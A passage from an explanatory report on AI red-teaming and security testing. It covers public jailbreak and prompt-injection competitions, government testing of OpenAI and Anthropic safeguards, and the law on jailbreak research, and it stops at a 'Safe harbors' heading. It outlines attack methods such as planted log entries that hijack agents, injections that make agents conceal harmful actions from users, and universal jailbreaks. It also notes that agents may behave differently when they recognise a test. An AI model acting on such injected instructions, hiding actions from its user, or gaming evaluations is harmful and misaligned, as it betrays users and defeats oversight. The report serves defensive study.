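Even a well-run independent test may not predict results in use, partly because laboratories test on an artificial mix of cases. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. In a test with that mix, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would be correct in nine out of ten of its alarms. If only one in 1,000 models on a public download site had a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A company would have to investigate more than 100 flagged models to find one with a real backdoor, so the detector might not be worth running.

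Attackers in a laboratory can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with 500. A company that limits the number of requests or closes suspicious accounts may therefore do better in practice than its defense did in the laboratory. An attacker who can practice on a copy of the system avoids those limits.

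Some laboratory defenses do not fit the product at all. *CausalArmor* could not be compared with three rival defenses, including one from the 2025 retest, because those defenses could not run in conversations between a user and an agent. DARPA raises a newer problem in its agenda for AI Forge. A capable agent may learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it, in which case a good score could show only that the agent had recognized the test.

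Tests on working products avoid some of these problems, but outsiders need the company's cooperation to do them thoroughly. UK AISI has such arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, against what it called the best-defended systems. The protections that companies add to their products had therefore not closed the gap found in the laboratory studies.

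## Public attack competitions

A public competition lets anyone who signs up attack the systems, often several hundred or several thousand people at once, while a laboratory test depends on the ideas of the few people who run it. Nasr and colleagues used such a contest alongside their automated attackers. Detailed records exist for four others: two exercises at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and two contests organized by Gray Swan, a company that attacks and secures AI models for its clients.

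### How a competition works

The organizer writes a list of tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number. AI developers provide the models, usually under made-up names so entrants cannot favor or single out a company. Entrants attack the models through a website and submit the conversations they think succeeded. People or software judge the submissions, and the organizer shares the record of attacks under terms agreed with the sponsors.

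| Event | Models from | Prizes | Judges | Who received the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Eight developers | Three graphics processors, from NVIDIA | An independent panel | Researchers, without company labels |
| DEF CON 2024 | The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | $7,400 in bounties | The developer and a partner | Everyone |
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Eight companies | $171,800, from UK AISI and companies | Software, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | The companies that co-sponsored it |
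| Prompt-injection contest, late 2025 | Nine companies | $40,000, from UK AISI and companies | Software | UK AISI and CAISI in full; companies in part |

### DEF CON 2023: eight chatbots and a long wait

According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, developers lost interest in the 2023 exercise after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Users were already posting its failures online, and the organizers seemed likely to do the same. By the end of January, AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, had decided to cancel. A trial with community-college students in March and support from the White House brought the developers back, but the final agreement also required the organizers to keep the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing what entrants found.

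In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own totals.)

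Only 29% of the conversations in the exercise were on the four tasks closest to security: finding the hidden card number, persuading a model to grant administrator rights, and two that involved making a model misbehave through crafted instructions. Most of the others concerned false information, bias and plain mistakes.

Judges accepted 76% of the submissions claiming a mathematical error, more than half of those on the card number and administrator rights, and 20% of those claiming a chatbot had excused human rights violations, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Entrants submitted only conversations they thought had worked, so these percentages are not the chatbots' failure rates.

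Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One entrant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot accepted the premise. Ordinary users make mistakes like this without intending an attack. Accounts differ on how well role-playing worked. ITPro Today reported that chatbots mostly resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, while the organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), listed role-play among the most successful strategies. The accounts may differ because familiar scripts failed and new stories worked.

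The organizers had promised a full report for February 2024, but it came out in early April, almost eight months after the event. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) noted that it covered only text. The data did not show which company's model produced which answer. Even labeled results would have been a poor way to compare the companies' entries, because some had entered research models with little safety training and others had entered complete systems with extra safeguards. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write the report, and all the partners could review it before publication.

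### DEF CON 2024: written reports on an open model

The following year, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* told entrants to show a statistical tendency rather than a single bad answer, which a developer can dismiss as a fluke. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the new format "less flashy and more procedural".

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which 495 people filed 200 reports in two days on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. A report had to show that the model's behavior contradicted its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet. A panel judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

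Most reports failed the first check, often because they gave one example of a known weakness. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Entrants then sent so many jailbreaks that by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. The early rejections and this change annoyed one security engineer, but he learned to gather better evidence and eventually earned $2,350.

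Another entrant, who had a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting this use, so the panel revised it to rule this out. The change warns careful users, but the model can still give legal advice. While reviewing reports, the panel also found that the organizers had set up the WildGuard filter too permissively. When it detected a harmful request, it only prompted OLMo to refuse, which made jailbreaks more likely to work.

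The judges came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so they were ruling on complaints about their own work. Volunteers helped entrants argue their cases, and the system logged every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide failed attempts. AI Village later published the raw data. The format's main drawback is the labor it takes. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and some reports required a lawyer or another specialist.

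### The agent challenge of spring 2025

Gray Swan's first large contest on agents ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Entrants tried to make 22 models with simulated tools commit 44 forbidden acts, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. In one scenario, a planted entry in a log file got an agent to give every user access to every file on a computer.

UK AISI was the main sponsor, calibrated the automated judging and ruled on appeals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies added to the prize money. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about 3.4%. Every model committed every forbidden act at least once, but some resisted much better than others:

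| Developer | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning 1.47%, without it 1.61%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.85%; Claude 3.5 Haiku 2.44% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 2.41%; o3 2.50%; o1 2.56%; GPT-4.5 2.58%; o3-mini 4.23%, or 4.75% on its high setting |
| Cohere | Command R 3.72% |
| xAI | Grok 2 4.15% |
| Mistral | Pixtral Large 6.23% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 5.89%; Llama 3.3 70B 6.49% |
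| Seven models whose developers asked not to be named | 2.99% to 4.64% |

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that prompt injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. They measured success per user session, which may be why their figures are higher than Gray Swan's. They also tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, failed on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not consistently more secure.

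### The prompt-injection contest of late 2025

Gray Swan's later contest dealt only with prompt injection. In most scenarios, it added the requirement that the agent hide the harmful action by giving the user an answer that showed no sign of it. For example, an agent sorting email might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 271,588 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. These rates cannot be used to judge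 whether models have improved since the spring, because the tasks and rules had changed.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The few that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Academics who can study only open models may therefore miss the attacks that matter most for the strongest commercial models.

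CAISI helped design the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt, and that competitions supply the new attacks.

Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and its models did best. The random names kept entrants from favoring one company, but a company could still benefit from scenarios that happened to resemble its models' training. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts and where all attacks succeeded less often. However, Anthropic's models had also done best in the spring, on different tasks and with UK AISI as the main sponsor.

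Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their models' usual filters, so the contest tested the models rather than the finished products. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, it has also run a three-week bounty for prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should give a better idea of the risks to customers.

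### University teams and public exercises

In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, which held its first finals in 2025, five university teams built and defended AI coding assistants while five others attacked them over several rounds. The winner on each side received $250,000. Defenders also had to keep their assistants useful, so they could not win by refusing every request. Amazon supported all ten teams during the contest, which gave students time to develop a method instead of a single trick. But the teams worked on a model that Amazon had made for the contest, so the results are weak evidence of how secure its products are.

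In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose competitions run with a public body. They argue that most people who can test AI at scale work for the big developers, and that smaller firms that build on those developers' models tend to assume the models are secure. A public competition would test the smaller firms' applications for them.

The proposal draws on three pilots in late 2024. In the first, held with NIST, 457 people enrolled to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. For the second, the organizers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software from four developers. The third, held with a Singapore government agency, was a test for cultural bias in nine countries. Kennedy and colleagues give almost no results, and several of them worked for Humane Intelligence,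 the nonprofit that organized the pilots. The tasks had little to do with security. Still, using an open contest to find a small skilled team is sensible, because a few entrants usually account for most of the activity. In the prompt-injection contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of it.

### What competitions can and cannot measure

Competitions are very good at showing that a flaw exists, because one successful attack with a log that others can check is enough. They are also fairly good at comparing models if the same people attack all of them under the same rules. The gap between 8.5% and 0.5% in the prompt-injection contest is much too large to be luck. Small gaps are weaker evidence, since a ranking that depends on a few dozen people could change if some of them had attacked a different model.

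Public attack competitions provide almost no information about how common harm is. Suppose an email assistant reads ten million messages a day and 0.5% of attacks on it succeed. If one message in 1,000 contains an attack, attackers will hijack the assistant 50 times a day. If one in a million does, they will hijack it about once every 20 days. Competitions can't measure how many ordinary messages contain attacks, because every participant is an attacker.

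The results are also a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-attempt attacks, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average even with less information. Successes also kept rising in step with attempts until the contest closed, which suggests entrants had not run out of attacks.

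In the spring challenge, the top five entrants tied at 924 successes, which is the number of combinations of 21 models and 44 forbidden acts. They had probably run out of targets, so the contest could not measure what else they could do.

Entrants usually find only the kinds of flaw they are asked to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the instructions to the attacker. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm produced more successes than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also produced more successes, while those that defined the harm produced fewer. The attackers were AI models, so people might respond differently. But the choice of tasks also matters. None of the four events let entrants tamper with training data, so they revealed nothing about poisoning,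 the attack companies feared most in the 2020 interviews.

### Publicity, cheap labor and withheld data

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that critics have called red teaming "security theater", meaning that it reassures the public without making anyone safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that the practice is central to corporate messaging although its meaning is unclear. The criticism fits the 2023 exercise best, because companies appeared alongside the White House and the anonymous results could not make any of them look worse than the others. It fits the late 2025 contest less well, because all 13 models were named and companies risked a bad public ranking. Google's model did worst. Of the attacks that were rerun, 16% succeeded against Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though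 nothing shows that the contest caused the improvement.

The complaint that these competitions rely on cheap labor is largely justified. The spring challenge cost its sponsors less than ten cents in prizes per attempt and about $2.77 per successful one. Only 161 of almost 2,000 entrants won any money, and the top ten took nearly a third of it. Many people enter for fun or to learn, and the ten best were offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. That is acceptable for a hobbyist, but a professional would be working mostly unpaid. Paying for every accepted report, as the 2024 exercise did, is fairer, although it requires limits on reports that are easy to mass-produce.

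Taxpayers also have a stake, since UK AISI helped pay for tests that profitable companies could have bought themselves. Public money is easier to justify if the public learns something from it, but the organizers have kept most of the successful attacks private. They published 95 from the prompt-injection contest, all against Qwen, and none of these worked on any closed model. An academic contest was far more open. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) released more than 137,000 conversations, and the charity Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. But the entrants were extracting secrets that other teams had hidden for the game, so publishing the conversations put few real users at risk.

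The case for withholding an attack that still works on a product does not apply to the names of the seven anonymous models in the spring challenge. Some of the models may have been unreleased at the time, but once a model is on sale, its customers would benefit from knowing how it performed.

Giving the complete record to UK AISI and CAISI is a reasonable compromise, since neither sells a model. The arrangement for companies is weaker, because each receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones but not those on competitors' closed models, even though many of those attacks would also work on its own models. Gray Swan could close much of this gap without publishing anything. It has already tried the attacks that succeeded on each model against all the others, so it could tell each developer which ones worked on its models.

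## Government testing of companies' AI products

CAISI and UK AISI have tested unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, attacked the companies' safeguards one part at a time and read internal documents, whereas entrants in a public competition can attack only what the organizers provide. Both companies published accounts of this work in September 2025.

### Agreements and levels of access

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to hand over a model, so testing starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first such agreements with CAISI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security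 Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. On the day CAISI announced its new agreements, UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

An agreement can give testers very different amounts of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe several levels:

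| What the company provides | What testers can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an outsider could break it | Which safeguard failed, and flaws that take longer to find |
| Unreleased models and safeguards | Flaws the company can repair before customers meet them | Flaws that appear only in the released version |
| A model without its safeguards | How much harmful help the model could give | How hard the safeguards are to beat |
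| Safeguards with some parts switched off, and the internal scores or reasoning of the monitoring models | Which part fails, and how close a failed attack came | Whether the complete system would have stopped the attack |
| Internal documents, such as safeguard designs and lists of known flaws | Where to look | Anything the company left out |

Testers want to switch off individual safeguards because they can then find weaknesses in the others with fewer attempts. Suppose an attack has to get past an input filter, the model's own training to refuse, and an output filter, and each independently stops 90% of attacks. Only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, so a tester with the ordinary product would need about 1,000 attempts to see one success. Testing each layer separately would take about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. Real layers are not independent, because a disguise that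 gets past one filter may also get past the next, so testers have to attack the complete system as well.

Neither company lists the model's parameters or training data among what it provided. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the access included training data, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Testers need the training data to search it for poisoned documents, and they need the parameters to use the weight analysis that TrojAI's teams developed for finding backdoors. The tests therefore provide good evidence about jailbreaks and prompt injection but probably little about poisoning.

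### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. Early access helped the CAISI team understand the agent's design. The team then attacked the released version and found two new flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

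CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. (This is OpenAI's account; CyberScoop attributes the misjudgment to OpenAI's engineers.) The team then combined these conventional software flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

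The case supports the 2022 workshop's advice to bring security staff and machine-learning specialists together. A security engineer working alone might have dismissed the two flaws, as CAISI nearly did. A machine-learning specialist might have hijacked the agent without noticing that this gave access to the user's accounts.

OpenAI made the repair impressively fast, probably because it fixed the conventional software flaws used in the attack rather than prompt injection, for which nobody has a complete fix. OpenAI does not say which part it repaired. If the agent can still be hijacked, as seems likely, another software flaw of this kind could make hijacking just as dangerous again.

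### Repeated tests of safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted much longer, from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also further trained some of its classifiers, the models that flag harmful text. Attacks on the complete product were especially useful because they exposed configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. Testing the model alone would have missed these mistakes.

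By the end of the tests, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many alarms while developing one. OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts during the tests, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The product may therefore have been safer than the jailbreaks that still worked suggest, although a determined attacker could open new accounts.

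CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They tested the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. They got past early versions with disguised requests and with prompt injections aimed at the classifiers. Anthropic patched the prompt injection vulnerabilities and improved its detection of disguised requests.

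After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that patching that attack would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This is the strongest evidence in either company's account that government testing changed a design rather than just adding to a list of blocked attacks. However, Anthropic gives no success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

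Anthropic found that testers uncovered more complex flaws in long collaborations than in single tests, because they came to know the system well. During critical periods the teams were in contact daily. The company sees bug bounties as a complement, since they bring in many reports from people with different skills. This division of labor seems sensible because it avoids using scarce government specialists to find flaws that a few hundred paid participants would find anyway.

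### What the companies' accounts leave out

The two agencies themselves published very little about these tests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are each a few paragraphs long, and both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The tested companies therefore wrote the main public record of the tests. OpenAI, for example, published UK AISI's opinion that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger.

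Both companies admitted to embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible. But neither says how many flaws the testers reported, how many remain unfixed or how many hours the work took. OpenAI does not say how long the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent had existed, whether anyone else had used them, or whether CAISI retried its attack after the repair.

These omissions could greatly affect how readers judge the results. Suppose testers report 20 flaws, and a company fixes eight, reduces nine and can do nothing about three. The company could describe only the eight, giving a true account in which every flaw has been fixed. There is no evidence that either company did this, but readers cannot rule it out. Companies have a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but that reason is much weaker for the number of flaws found and fixed.

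### Weaknesses in every system

The UK AI Security Institute has also published results across companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research, up to October 2025, on more than 30 systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

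Some safeguards had become much harder to beat. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Seven hours of work costs about £600 at a salary of £145,000 a year, the most that UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders. An attacker's main obstacle is therefore finding the expertise. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

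A comparison of two unnamed systems is weak evidence of a general trend. The institute found uneven progress. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models that resisted requests about biological weapons were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. The institute thinks the difference depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

In May 2026, The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

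As with the retest of 12 published defenses, the finding about "every system" shows that determined specialists can find a weakness, not that criminals will. It also gives customers little help in choosing between products. The institute says it does not aim to compare particular models or developers, and a hospital that wants to avoid the system that was broken in ten minutes cannot learn which one it was.

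### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process for government access to the most powerful models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
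3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners will get early access.

A draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the order itself, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

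The order's test measures how well a model could attack other people's systems, whereas in the 2025 tests CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent to find out whether someone could turn it against its user. A model that is poor at hacking could still follow every instruction that a stranger hides in an email. The two properties are related, since weak safeguards matter more on a model that is good at hacking, but completing the order's test does not show that a company's own product is secure.

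On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details of the tests. The official did not say how the government would measure models or report the results. The framework was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

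クラウド Watch (2026), a Japanese technology site, reported in August that the US review leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, the gap is serious, because testing before release is the only chance to catch a flaw before people download the model. UK AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models and that the developer cannot repair copies people already have.

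### Is it a licensing system?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes the government to require a license or other permission to release a model. Many observers concluded from events in the following weeks that the United States nonetheless had such a requirement.

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on June 12. They returned on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. OpenAI cooperated but said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*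 (2026) reported that the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the arrangement is voluntary only in name. An article in Just Security makes the main opposing argument, that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress and that courts would soon stop it if it tried.

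That argument about formal permits is strong, but it does not cover what happened in June. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no permit requirement for a court to strike down. With Anthropic, the government used export controls, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls a strained fit. Both sides can therefore be right, since the order created no license but the government still controlled two releases. The companies also lacked the protections that a proper licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" and says that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

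The dispute matters for security testing because the 2025 collaborations depended on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic showed testers unfinished safeguards, knowing the testers would find vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability can now delay a release, companies have a reason to show testers less. But under a purely voluntary system, the least careful company can refuse all testing, even though its customers may need it most.

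One remedy would be to separate the people who help companies repair their safeguards from those who influence release decisions. The United States seems to be moving the other way. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and now has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### How independent are government testers?

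Having no product to sell is only one argument for using government testers. Anthropic particularly valued their knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Government testers also have inside access to competing companies, so if they find a weakness at one, they can look for it at the others. The companies would be reluctant to give each other that access.

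Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI when he was prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But voluntary testing still gives companies some influence over their testers, because they decide how much to show and may give less access to an agency that publishes harsh findings. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may value the tests and also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

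A testing institute's access to models can also depend on another government. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Trump administration later asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The administration had reversed this request by October 11, restoring the institute's access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

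Both agencies are small for the job. UK AISI has about 100 employees. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Split evenly among the five companies with which it has announced agreements, that would be $2 million each, with nothing left for its work on standards. UK AISI also has to recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Testers who expect to return to industry may still not want to offend a future employer.

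CAISI has had more trouble with politics than with companies. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters reported a plan to have three senior officials report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the center. Supporters of closer ties told ABC News that the center could gain influence and money, while critics feared that it might soften its findings to please the industry. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its test reports, which left outsiders with little evidence for judging its work.

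ABC News compares AI testing with car safety. The US government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, and anyone who doubts a result can buy the same car and repeat the test. An AI tester cannot publish an attack that still works, and an outsider cannot buy an unreleased model. But CAISI and UK AISI could name each product they tested, how long they took to break it, and whether the fix held up in a retest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith". If results are too sensitive to publish, an agency could ask a university team to repeat some of the tests in confidence, and then announce whether the team got the same results.

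## Flaw reports from outside researchers: permission, law and disclosure

Government testers work by agreement with the developer, but most university researchers have only an ordinary account. Suppose a doctoral student finds that one way of phrasing requests gets chatbots from four companies to give detailed hacking advice. The student wants the companies to fix the flaw, and wants to publish a paper about it afterward. Coordinated disclosure usually follows this order for conventional software, but with a jailbreak the process can stall at almost every step.

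### Permission to test

The student has probably broken the rules, because terms of service generally forbid users to seek output that the developer prohibits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms often let a company close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. One researcher they name is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without refunding the fees.

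A ban can also end a researcher's other projects on the same system. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore choose milder subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with such research, so it cannot show how many others gave up.

Lawsuits are a less likely but more frightening risk. A company could sue for breach of its terms or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although it is unclear whether that law covers an unusual prompt typed into an ordinary account. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also concerns security flaws, so a study of biased answers might fall outside it. The workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on advised against changing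 the anti-hacking laws. Without such changes, researchers rely heavily on companies' promises.

### The 2024 copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a lawful purpose. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition from Jonathan Weiss to let researchers get around access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, and several academics argued for a broader exemption covering research into AI trustworthiness.

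Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption. The office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reasons that a lock, under the law, requires the user to supply information or go through some process to gain access. A chatbot's filters and safety training do not work this way, since an almost endless variety of prompts will get an answer. A jailbreak does not break a lock, because the system processes it like any other prompt. Opening a new account after a ban does not either, provided the login details are valid.

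The office also found no proof that the law had deterred anyone. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated attempts got the team's accounts suspended, but nothing suggested that copyright law was a reason. The same team had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Southen had finished his project by opening more accounts. The 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, which supporters of the exemption cited, gave no example of research abandoned because of section 1201.

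The student's testing may still be legal despite the refusal. Perlmutter warned that an exemption could imply that testing outside its terms was illegal, when it probably wasn't. However, her opinion does not bind a court, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office, read the law differently. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as breaking a lock. NTIA (2024) also complained of software vendors that use access controls to resist research into their products' flaws. A cautious university lawyer could take the agencies' disagreement as a reason to forbid the project.

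The ruling gave researchers no protection from bans. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms and suggested that Congress or another agency might address those difficulties. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Safe harbors

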